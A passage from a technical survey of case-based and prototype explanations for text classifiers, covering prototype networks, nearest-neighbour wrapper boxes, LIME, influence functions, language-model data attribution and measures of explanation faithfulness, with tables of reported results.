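They also tested whether changing the prototypes changes what the model writes. Suppressing 86 of 16,384 prototypes, chosen because they favoured sexual words, lowered the average rating for sexual content from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the rated quality of the text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a plausible display because it shows that these prototypes affected the output, though it does not show that the training passages displayed beside them did.

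PRISM estimates the influence of training texts in about 1/470 of the time that an established method needs for each query. The fast version kept roughly 80% of the top-ranked texts found by a slower version of the same calculation. Retraining models without the highly ranked texts would test the estimates more directly, but Ley and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Prototypes compared with individual cases

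Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people categorise things by comparing them with a typical example or with many remembered ones. Experiments have not settled the equivalent question for text classifiers, partly because few change only whether the classifier uses learned prototypes or individual cases.

One of the closer comparisons comes from detecting machine-written text. *MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses eight prototypes for human writing and eight for machine writing. It finds the prototype of each kind that is most similar to the text and subtracts one similarity from the other. Only two prototypes determine each result, so an exact explanation would be much shorter than for ProtoTEx. Han and colleagues compared the detector with DeTeCtive, which uses a nearest-neighbour vote. Both used the same encoder and training data, but the two methods train the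 encoder with different objectives.

In *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments*, Sourati, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) adapted ProtoTEx to fallacy classification with several classes, using 49 positive prototypes and one negative prototype. They compared it with a network that takes retrieved arguments as input and has the same design as the one in the 2023 study of fallacies. The comparison is therefore between two neural networks, not between prototypes and a vote.

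Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues, in *Explainable Classification of Internet Memes*, labelled memes by their most similar prototype, using features from pretrained text and image models. Their alternative trains a neural classifier on the same features and retrieves similar memes only after the label is chosen. It scored five to six points higher, but retrieving individual memes did not contribute to that gain because it happened after the decision.

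The table lists these results as F1 scores, except for machine-written text (the average of the shares of human and machine texts correctly identified) and hateful memes (accuracy).

| Task | Prototypes | Individual cases | Role of the individual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.75 | 0.67 | Vote on the label |
| Machine-written text, mixed sources (MAGE) | 0.951 | 0.948 | Vote on the label |
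| Machine-written text, deliberately altered (RAID) | 0.882 | 0.877 | Vote on the label |
| Machine-written text, new languages (M4) | 0.860 | 0.927 | Vote on the label |
| Fallacies, four broad classes | 0.695 | 0.827 | Input to a neural network |
| The same, on climate change | 0.573 | 0.466 | Input to a neural network |
| Fallacies, thirteen classes | 0.574 | 0.627 | Input to a neural network |
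| The same, on climate change | 0.166 | 0.245 | Input to a neural network |
| Misogynous memes | 0.648 | 0.701 | Shown after the decision |
| Hateful memes | 0.554 | 0.609 | Shown after the decision |

Prototypes did better than voting by individual cases, or about as well, except on new languages. A large collection of cases may preserve unusual kinds of human writing that eight prototypes miss, although the difference in training could also explain that exception. On fallacies, prototypes did better only when the classes were broad and the subject was new. The other network scored 0.466 on that test, no better than guessing labels at their usual frequencies (0.468), so closely matched arguments seem to have been of little use once the subject changed.

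The best number of prototypes varies between systems. Han and colleagues got their best result with eight per class, but accuracy on MAGE fell by less than a point with either one or 32. The fallacy classifier was much more sensitive to the number and worked best with 50 or 100 in total. Its prototypes did not each represent a single class, and one strongly represented six different fallacies. A sentence shown for that prototype could not explain why the network chose one of the six over the others.

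Prototypes may also represent something other than the distinction the user cares about. In Han and colleagues' detector, 93% of the texts assigned to one human prototype were Yelp reviews, and 75% of those assigned to one machine prototype were scientific writing. No single language model produced more than a quarter of the texts assigned to any machine prototype. The prototypes seem to follow genre, and the detector did badly on genres missing from its training data. It recognised only 14% of human-written short stories as human when it was trained without texts from the same collection. A writer whose story was wrongly flagged might be shown a machine-written text that resembles it mainly in genre.

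In the fallacy study, retrieved arguments and learned prototypes can explain the same prediction very differently. One argument says that students should have their textbooks in exams because surgeons have X-rays and lawyers have briefs. The retrieved arguments are about doctors who consult medical books and surgeons who use guidebooks, while the sentences nearest the prototype are faulty syllogisms about Paul Newman's films and about Julia Roberts and a Prius. Both systems correctly chose "fallacy of logic". The retrieved arguments are easier to recognise as similar, but the syllogisms come closer to isolating a flaw in form. For "Everyone knows that teenagers are lazy", a faulty generalisation, the retrieved arguments are also about teenagers, but the prototype's sentences are about a housing development on a lake and a member of the Jackson Five. Both systems were right again, but few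 readers would see how the prototype's sentences relate to the argument.

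## Transparent classifiers built on a neural network's representations

A prototype network such as ProtoTEx learns its prototypes and encoder together. A simpler design takes a trained network and replaces only its output layer with a nearest-neighbour vote, a decision tree or a set of clusters, which assigns the label from the embedding. This is a pipeline, like Wiedemann and colleagues' vote over BERT embeddings, so the system can list the training examples that determined the label.

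### Searching every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, trace the idea to Caruana and colleagues, who in 1999 suggested comparing a one-layer network's representations of a new input and the training data to find the training examples that best explain the network's prediction. Papernot and McDaniel instead used the nearest training examples to make the prediction, and they searched for these neighbours at every layer.

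For each possible label j, their method counts the neighbours that disagree:

α(x, j) = Σ (number of the k nearest training examples whose label is not j), summed over all layers

It then compares this count with the counts for labelled held-out examples. The score of label j is the share of held-out examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbours, and the method predicts the label with the highest score. Suppose the shop's network has four layers and k is 75, which gives 300 neighbours. If 30 of them disagree with "billing", and 600 of 750 held-out messages have 30 or more disagreeing neighbours, "billing" scores 0.8. If the highest-scoring label instead had 180 disagreeing neighbours, and only 15 held-out messages had at least that many, its score would be 0.02. Papernot and McDaniel call the highest score "credibility". A low value indicates that the training data hardly support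 the prediction.

On three image datasets, changing the classifier shifted accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) found similarly small shifts for text, at most 0.4 points across six tasks, including classifying film reviews by sentiment and questions by topic.

However, one of their networks used 75 neighbours from each of five layers, so 375 votes decided each label. Wallace and colleagues did not show these cases to anyone. They used them to score each word, by deleting it and measuring how far the share of neighbours that agreed with the prediction fell. This method highlighted an average of 3.65 words in film review sentences of about 20 words, compared with 5.79 when the score was based on the network's own confidence. In "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful", it correctly did not highlight the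 film's negative-sounding title. It worked less well on reviews that gave the same opinion in several ways, because the remaining words still supported the prediction after one was deleted.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) examined the nearest neighbours of misclassified texts to find misleading patterns in the training data. They also improved predictions by combining the neighbours' vote with the network's own output, though the neighbours then account for only part of the decision.

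### Wrapper boxes

Su, Li and Lease (2024), in *Wrapper Boxes*, simplified the design and tested it on seven language models. They take the embedding from the layer just before the output, average it over the words of the text, and give it to one of three classic classifiers, which they call wrapper boxes:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier lets the five closest training examples vote, each counting equally.
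- A decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers in the embedding. The answers lead to a "leaf", and the training examples in that leaf vote.
- A clustering method divides the training examples into two or three groups, one per label. A new text gets the majority label of the group whose centre is closest.

One task was to recognise toxic speech in 9,900 short statements that GPT-3 had written and people had labelled. The other was natural language inference, in which the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. That dataset has about 569,000 pairs of sentences. Su and colleagues first trained three of the language models on each task, with these F1 scores:

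| Task | Language model | Own output layer | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic speech | BART-large | 68.9 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Toxic speech | DeBERTa-large | 72.2 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| Toxic speech | Flan-T5-large | 66.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| Inference | BART-large | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 87.7 |
| Inference | DeBERTa-large | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
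| Inference | Flan-T5-large | 90.8 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

Su and colleagues call the results "largely comparable" and report significant differences in 6 of 48 comparisons for toxic speech and 13 of 48 for inference. But their tables contain only 36 comparisons per task (three models, three classifiers and four measures), of which 7 are significant for toxic speech (19%) and 13 for inference (36%). The original network did better in all 13 on inference, though mostly by less than one percentage point. On toxic speech, the wrapper boxes did better in three of the seven, all in precision, and worse in four, all in recall. With DeBERTa, for example, the decision tree raised precision from 70.5% to 76.1% but lowered recall from 73.9% to 62.1%, so a moderator would get fewer false alarms but miss more toxic statements.

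The other four models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, had no training on the tasks. Su and colleagues conclude that the wrapper boxes strongly outperform them. The comparison is uneven because the language models were given only an instruction, while the wrapper boxes learned from thousands of labelled examples. Llama 3 still had a higher F1 on toxic speech (65.8) than any of its wrapper boxes (59.5 to 61.3), although the wrapper boxes had higher accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings would be a fairer baseline.

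Su and colleagues trained such a classifier, a logistic regression, as an intermediate step. The wrapper boxes for these four models received its output scores instead of the embeddings, because using the embeddings directly could greatly reduce accuracy. Two statements could therefore become neighbours because the regression scored them as equally toxic, even if they were about different things.

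### What the cases explain

Su and colleagues state that the retrieved cases explain the wrapper box's decision, not the original network's, and that the two models can give different labels. A company that wants a faithful explanation has to use the wrapper box's label. If it keeps the network's label and shows the wrapper box's neighbours beside it, it has built a twin-system.

The explanation also covers only the last step, in which the wrapper box classifies the network's embeddings. When Su and colleagues divided DeBERTa's embeddings of the toxic speech training data into two clusters, one contained 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other 1,671 toxic and 129 benign. The network had therefore almost separated the classes before the wrapper box was applied. The wrapper box's cases show which group a new statement falls into and which other statements are in it, but not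 which words led the network to place it there.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) count nearest neighbours as a transparent model, but say that only the algorithm's steps remain transparent when the features or distances are complex. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that the neighbours themselves may be too complex to interpret when the data have many dimensions. This is less of a problem for short texts, because people can read them even though their embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

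### Using 50 cases and showing 5

Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. A classifier uses n cases and shows m of them. Showing all n is faithful but may be too much to read, while showing fewer is simpler but incomplete. Using fewer cases allows a short display to include them all, but may reduce accuracy.

Suppose the shop's sorter lets 50 messages vote, and billing beats delivery by 29 to 21. Of the five closest messages, two are billing and three are delivery. The shop could explain the decision in several ways:

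| Cases used | Cases shown | Label | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All 50 | Billing | The whole vote, which few people would read |
| 50 | The 5 closest | Billing | A majority for delivery, contradicting the label |
| 50 | The 5 closest billing messages | Billing | Unanimous support, with 21 opposing votes hidden |
| 50 | The 3 closest billing and 2 closest delivery messages | Billing | Roughly the right balance, with 45 votes missing |
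| 5 | All 5 | Delivery | The whole vote, but for a different label |

When the closest cases contradict the label, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest group of cases in which the majority matches it. The fourth option does this, and it would be even more accurate if the screen also showed the full count of 29 to 21.

*Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, gives a real example of a contradictory display. One statement opposed government services for people "who cannot help themselves", and the nearest-neighbour classifier labelled it benign. The closest training example, which denied that society must provide for such people, was labelled "harmful". At least three of the other four neighbours must have been labelled benign, but a user who saw only the closest one would be confused.

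In these experiments, nearest-neighbour classifiers gave similar results with one, three, five, seven or nine neighbours, so a system could use five and show them all with little loss in performance. A user could easily read five social media posts, but not five scientific articles.

The other two classifiers cannot give explanations that are both short and complete. The decision tree for toxic speech applied at most three tests to each statement, so it had at most eight leaves for 6,980 training statements, an average of over 870 per leaf. For the cluster-based classifier, a complete explanation of any benign label would be the same 5,180 statements.

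### Removing cases to change a decision

Another way to explain a decision is to find a set of training examples whose removal would change it. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) presents two methods for this, and Su and colleagues adapted the task to wrapper boxes.

With nearest neighbours, the program deletes the closest case with the predicted label, adds the next closest case to the vote, and repeats until the label changes. Suppose three of the five closest messages are labelled billing, two are labelled delivery, and the sixth closest is also labelled delivery. Deleting one billing message brings in the sixth, and delivery wins by three to two. This search took under a second per text because nothing needs retraining. For trees and clusters, the program removes cases in batches, refits the classifier after each batch, and then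 tries to shrink the set of removed cases.

Yang and colleagues' methods work on logistic regression. The fast one uses influence functions to estimate the effect of removing examples. The slow one starts with the whole training set as its candidate set and repeatedly reduces it. Su and colleagues applied all the methods to DeBERTa's embeddings. In the table, coverage is the share of test texts for which a method proposed a set, and correctness is the share for which removing that set changed the label. The median size is calculated only from the sets whose removal changed the label.

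| Classifier | Toxic speech: coverage | Correctness | Median size | Inference: coverage | Correctness | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fast | 27.5% | 27.1% | 51 | 89.8% | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slow | 27.5% | 26.5% | 33 | 89.8% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 211 | 100% | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12.0% | 12.0% | 24 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 89 |
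| Clusters | 100% | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 100% | 140,523 |

Nearest neighbours gets perfect scores by design, because if the program keeps deleting cases with the predicted label, another label must eventually win. The comparison also involves different classifiers, so it does not show which search method is better on the same model. Yang and colleagues designed their methods for two labels, but the inference task has three. Su and colleagues suspect that uneven class sizes were the problem on toxic speech. When they reran the fast method on Yang and colleagues' datasets, it succeeded for 64% of film reviews and 90% of tweets, but only 7% of essays, where the classes were also very uneven.

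For half of the toxic speech decisions, the program had to delete 211 or more statements to change the label, although only five voted. Deleting those five would usually leave the label unchanged, because other statements with the same label would take their places. A large set can be a sign that the decision is robust, as Su and colleagues point out, but most people could not check that many statements.

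Someone contesting a decision may do better by challenging labels. Suppose a moderator removes a post as toxic, and its author sees the five nearest statements, whose labels decided the result. If the author shows that one of them is mislabelled, the platform can correct the label and recount the votes. With two possible labels and five equal votes, changing the result takes at most three corrections. The author would still need good grounds for each correction, and could not easily challenge the distances used to select the five statements.

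Neither kind of challenge changes the embeddings. DeBERTa learned them from all the training examples, including those the program later deletes, so the tests do not show what a system that had never seen those examples would have decided. Su and colleagues also did not test whether the retrieved sets help anyone contest a decision.

### Case structure inside the network

Wrapper boxes replace the network's decision. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether the network's own decision can be traced to individual training cases. They used small networks that choose among three actions from tables of numbers, so the results may not apply to language models.

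Their starting point was case-based decision theory, in which a person values an action by its results in past cases, giving more weight to more relevant cases. Yan and colleagues took the network's last hidden layer and fitted a linear model on it to predict the return from each action. Algebra then turns the fitted score for an action a into a sum over training cases:

Q(x, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × rᵢ(a)

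Here rᵢ(a) is the return from action a in case i, and αᵢ(x) is the weight of that case for the new input x. Any hidden layer allows such a sum, even in an untrained network, so the sum's existence proves little. The experiments therefore tested whether the contributions were correct and whether the fitted scores gave the same choices as the network.

In an artificial task with a known pattern of contributions, the recovered contributions had a correlation of 0.600 with the true pattern, compared with close to zero for three scores modelled on existing attribution methods. On tasks based on electricity bidding, income and credit card data, the fitted model chose the same action as the network 99.2%, 98.3% and 95.3% of the time, respectively.

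However, the weights often cannot be read as relevance, because many are negative and relevance should never be. All 250 bidding inputs that Yan and colleagues examined had some negative weights, and on average 44% of the weights were negative. A case with a negative weight counts against an action that succeeded in that case, so the case is hard to present to a user as a precedent.

As with twin-systems, a rule that agreed with the network's decisions did not necessarily reach them for similar reasons. Yan and colleagues built a separate case-based rule that used the 50 most similar cases, and it chose the same bid as the network 95.9% of the time. But for the most aggressive bid, the correlation between the rule's support and the network's score was only 0.112.

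A short list of cases can mislead here as well. In one bidding decision, the fitted model preferred the low bid to the medium one by 7.99. Yan and colleagues list three cases that support this choice and three that oppose it, but together these six favour the medium bid by 0.70. The other 13,426 training cases decide the result, favouring the low bid by 8.70. In the artificial task, Yan and colleagues deleted the ten cases that most supported a decision and refitted the model. This did not clearly reduce the decision's margin, and the effect was not clearly different from that of deleting ten cases at random.

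## Comparison with explanations of black-box classifiers

Many organisations would rather keep a trained network's own decisions than replace its last layer with a vote. They then have to explain a black box, usually by listing either the input words or the training examples that influenced a decision.

Suppose a network labels the comment "Only an idiot would vote for that clown" as toxic. The table uses invented results to show how three methods might explain the label. The third method replaces the network's label with a vote.

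| Method | What a moderator sees | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | "idiot" +0.4, "clown" +0.4 | Which words raise the network's score for this comment? | Thousands of runs of the network on altered comments |
| Influence functions | "What a clown you are" (toxic) and four other training comments | Which training comments, if absent, would have lowered the score most? | Minutes of computing per comment, even for a small language model |
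| Nearest neighbours | The five closest stored comments, four toxic and one harmless | Which stored comments decided the label? | Keeping and searching the case base |

### Word weights

LIME can explain any classifier because it needs only the classifier's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. It deletes random sets of words from the comment, gets the network's score for each altered version, and fits a linear model that may use only a limited number of words. The fit minimises

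Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², summed over all versions z

where f(z) is the network's score, g(z) is the linear model's score, and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original comment. The coefficients of the linear model are the word weights.

A linear model can misrepresent how words combine. Suppose the network gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.9 if it contains "idiot", "clown" or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. If the four combinations count equally, the best linear model gives each insult a weight of 0.4. But it predicts 1.1 with both insults, 0.7 with one and 0.3 with neither, because it cannot express that either insult is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation in such cases, and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

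The random deletions are another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to them, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered versions. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

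Saliency methods require less computation but need access to the network's internals. They compute how a small change in each word's embedding would affect the score, which takes roughly one extra pass through the network.

Word weights can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's word weights showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME could identify the word, but only the training examples could show why the classifier had learned to rely on it.

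### Influential training examples

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the network had trained without a particular example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the technique from robust statistics and applied it to black-box models. For training example i,

influence(i) = g(new) · H⁻¹ g(i)

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient g(i) lists how the loss on training example i would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters. The gradient g(new) does the same for the new text, treating the predicted label as correct. If the two gradients point the same way, a change that helps the network fit the training example also makes it more confident in its prediction for the new text.

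H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse converts the training example's gradient into how far the parameters would move. They move less where the curvature is high, because moving them there raises the loss on the other examples more. With a single parameter, gradients of −2 and −3, and a curvature of 6, the influence is (−2 × −3)/6 = 1. With a curvature of 2, it is 3.

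Removing a training example with positive influence should lower the network's confidence in the label it gave the new text, and removing one with negative influence should raise it. An influential example does not have to resemble the new text in any way a reader would notice.

The theory of influence functions holds only for models whose loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, and only if training has reached it. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, although Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be informative. The estimates are also hard to compute. Storing the full Hessian of BERT would take about 12 petabytes, so programs approximate the product of the Hessian and a gradient instead.

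### Influence, similarity and saliency on text

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) tested influence-function estimates on two BERT classifiers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for whether one sentence follows from another (inference). Each classifier had 10,000 training examples, and scoring all of them for one new text took about ten minutes on a graphics processor.

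When Han and colleagues removed the most positively influential 10% of training examples and retrained the model, average confidence fell by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and hardly changed it for inference. The influence estimates therefore identified examples that affected the model's confidence, at least when removed in large groups.

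They then compared influence with saliency by deleting one word from the new text and checking how many of the most influential training examples (the top 0.1%) stayed the same. For sentiment, 65% stayed after they deleted the word that most supported the label, and 84% after they deleted a word of middling saliency. This is expected, since deleting a more important word should change the explanation more. For inference, deleting the word that most opposed the label caused the largest change, with only 33% staying the same. The two methods thus gave compatible explanations for sentiment but not for inference, where the label depends on how words in two sentences relate.

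In one inference example, the network correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The most influential training pairs did not involve secretaries or passive verbs. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The two sentences in each pair shared many words, which suggested that the network was relying on word overlap rather than grammar. A moderator who saw only one of these pairs would probably be baffled, but a developer who looked at several could spot the pattern. Han and colleagues caution that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the network used word overlap as a shortcut.

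In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a plain similarity search would do as well as methods such as influence functions. They ranked the training examples by each method, removed the top 50 or 500, retrained BERT, and measured how far the probability of the original label fell. To save time, they computed influence functions only for the network's last layer.

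| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Embedding similarity (cosine) | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Embedding similarity (Euclidean) | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Gradients without the Hessian | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |

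As Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude, similarity search was competitive, but it fell clearly behind when they removed 500 inference examples. Leaving out the Hessian made little difference. Influence functions took about five minutes per text over the top five layers and under 0.01 seconds over the last layer, while similarity search took under 0.0001 seconds.

The source of the embeddings also mattered. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at texts that the inference network had got wrong because of word overlap, and checked whether each method retrieved training pairs with high overlap. The average overlap was 0.40 for random pairs, 0.56 for the closest pairs by cosine similarity in the network's own embeddings, and 0.38 for the closest pairs in embeddings from a general-purpose sentence model. A search in another model's embeddings can find texts on the same subject but miss the shortcut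 that the network used.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) checked how often the top-ranked training example had the label the model predicted. Averaged over image, text and tabular data, the rate was 37% for influence functions, 89% for cosine similarity in the last hidden layer, and 99.6% for cosine similarity between gradients.

Influence functions did badly because their scores depend on the length of the gradient as well as its direction. A training comment with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9, while an odd or mislabelled comment with a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 2. The same few extreme examples therefore ranked highest for many unrelated inputs. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length.

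However, this test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Gradient similarity almost always picks an example with the predicted label, partly because the gradient of a training example depends on its label. A faithful display can fail the test, for example when the closest message is a complaint but two enquiries outvote it.

### Tracing a language model's output

Large language models make the problem harder because they have far more parameters and training text than these classifiers. Evidence on which methods work is also mixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching for shared words beat influence functions at finding the source of a fact in tests by Akyürek and colleagues (2022) and Chang and colleagues (2025), but did worse in tests by Jiao and colleagues (2026).

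To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a language model with about four billion parameters on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from documents they had written, so they knew the correct sources. They then counted how many of these sources each method ranked at the top.

TRAK, an approximation of influence functions, found about 90% of the sources for the function facts when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced its success to almost nothing. Searching for shared words worked well throughout, helped by the unusual function names. Comparing the model's final-layer representations worked badly throughout, so the nearest texts in a language model's embeddings may not be the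 source of its answer.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two details of the calculation. The usual methods average over every word of a document, although only a few words state the fact. The standard loss also multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the word. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to predict its words with 99% probability, those words keep only a hundredth of their weight. For one simple method, removing this factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised the share of sources found from 1% to 100%. Across several methods, the two changes added 35 to 72 percentage points.

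The corrected loss also helped on an existing benchmark, where researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Invented facts with exact answers are still easier to trace to training documents than a judgement such as whether a comment is toxic, which may depend on thousands of examples.

Other recent methods avoid the Hessian. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the model slightly towards its own output and slightly away from it, and measure how the loss on each training text changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the inverse Hessian intractable at the scale of its model and instead retrieves the training passages most similar to the output. It states that the similarity scores do not come from the model's own computation and do not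 estimate the effect of removing a passage. *DebugLM* (2026) adds that influence estimates become unstable when a model is trained in several stages on different data, as most current models are.

The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) separates attribution that preserves the source, as when a system retrieves a document and answers from it, from attribution that infers the source afterwards. A case-based classifier preserves its sources because it looks up the cases before it decides. Inferring sources afterwards can still be worth the effort. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive contribution is explanation, because knowing which examples shaped a model is not enough to decide what to train it on next.

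### Carrying a network's weights to its twin

A twin-system also finds its cases afterwards, using a nearest-neighbour search based on what the network has learned. Keane and Kenny survey the main options.

A Korean group around Shin and Park tested several ways of computing one weight per feature for the whole dataset, beginning in 1999. In the "sensitivity" method, the program sets a feature to zero in each training case and averages the change in the network's prediction:

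weight(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ with feature j set to zero)|

The nearest-neighbour search then gives more weight to the features with higher values. The group worked with tables, in which every case has a value for every feature, but most words are missing from most texts. Suppose the insult "clown" occurs in 5 of 1,000 comments and deleting it changes the score by 0.4 each time. Its weight is 0.002. If "you" occurs in 500 comments and deleting it changes the score by only 0.02, its weight is 0.01, five times as high. The twin would rank comments that share "you" with the new comment above comments that share "clown".

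Local weights, computed separately for each new text, avoid this. Nugent and Cunningham's linear model and LIME both produce such weights. With weights of 0.4 for both "idiot" and "clown", the search would find comments that contain these words. It might also find a friendly comment about a circus clown, because the weights describe how the network behaves near the new comment, not near the stored one.

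A third option, from Caruana and colleagues, is to compare hidden-layer representations, which requires no word weights. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' result on word overlap supports this choice for text.

The evidence on whether local weights are better than global ones is inconclusive. The Korean group found local weights much better, but their method trained a network to produce weights instead of predictions, so it could not explain an existing classifier. In later tests that Keane and Kenny describe, LIME's local weights were not appreciably better than the global ones.

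### Dodge's case against showing cases

Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that developers should not explain a classifier by showing similar training cases unless it is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to one. Dodge's objections concern soundness, distance, the strength of the evidence, and access to the training data. Dodge also cites evidence that people dislike such explanations.

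An explanation is sound if everything it says about the system is true. Showing similar cases implies that the classifier decided by similarity, which is false for most classifiers. The cases can even contradict the decision. In an earlier experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, Dodge and colleagues explained each prediction by counting the training cases with identical features. For 16% of the test instances, fewer than half of the identical cases had the predicted label. Identical cases were common because the records had few features. Long texts are rarely identical, but the close matches shown by a case-based twin can contradict the network's prediction in the same way.

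Distance is a problem because the same distance can matter a great deal near a class boundary but be irrelevant farther away. The data may also lack relevant features. Dodge gives the example of car insurance, where driving records leave out risk tolerance and drinking. Dodge also shows that adding or removing a feature can change which case is nearest.

Dodge compares displaying nearby cases as evidence to "proof by example", a known fallacy. If only half of the nearby cases have the predicted label, they barely support it. Even if all of them have it, they show only that similar cases share the label, not how the system reached its decision or why the decision was right.

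The final, practical objection is that someone must have kept the training data and have permission to show them. A stored case can identify a person even without a name if it combines enough details.

The objection about soundness largely disappears, as Dodge concedes, if the classifier itself decides by cases, the label comes from their vote, and the display includes every case that voted.

Contradictions like those in the 16% cannot occur with two labels and an odd number of equally weighted votes, because most of the voting cases must have the winning label. They can still occur when votes are weighted by similarity or when there are more than two labels. With four labels, for example, one label can win with two votes out of five.

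The objection about weak evidence still applies, in a different form. If the system labels a comment toxic by a vote of three toxic comments to two harmless ones, the evidence for the label is weak, but the display accurately shows that the decision was based on it. The user can see how the system reached its answer, but not whether the people who labelled the three toxic comments were right.

Nearly all of the objection about distance still applies. The user cannot tell what a distance of 0.2 means, and missing information now affects the decision as well as the explanation. If the comment about the clown is a joke between friends, and the stored comments do not record who was speaking to whom, the five nearest comments may all be irrelevant.

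Access to data is a bigger problem for a case-based classifier, because it needs its cases to run, whereas a trained network can run without its training data. A developer can address this by building the case base from texts that the organisation is allowed to publish, though this may reduce accuracy.

### Measuring consistency and sufficiency

Soundness can be a matter of degree. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of how well an explanation fits a classifier. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same label. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same label, even if its own explanation is different.

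Suppose a twin explains each decision with the closest stored comment. For some new comments, that is "You vote like an idiot", and the network labels 80% of them toxic and 20% harmless. Consistency is then 0.8 for the toxic ones and 0.2 for the harmless ones, an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the closest stored comment had decided the label, all these new comments would have the same label and consistency would be 1.

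Measuring sufficiency requires a definition of when a stored case "applies" to a new text. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a case applies either when it is the nearest one to the text or when it lies within a fixed distance of it. Under the first definition, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest case has perfect sufficiency, but a person must search the whole case base to check that a case is the nearest. The second definition is easier to check, but sufficiency may fall below 1 because a text within the fixed distance of the displayed case can be closer to a case with the other label.

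A classifier that gives five cases equal votes also has perfect consistency if it shows all five, because the same five cases always give the same result. If the votes are weighted by similarity, this holds only if the classifier also shows the similarities.

LIME's explanations are not always consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether two numbers have the same sign. It assigns different labels to (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5), but LIME explains both the same way, with a weight of 0.44 for the second number and none for the first. SHAP, another feature attribution method, is perfectly consistent because its weights always add up to the classifier's score minus a constant.

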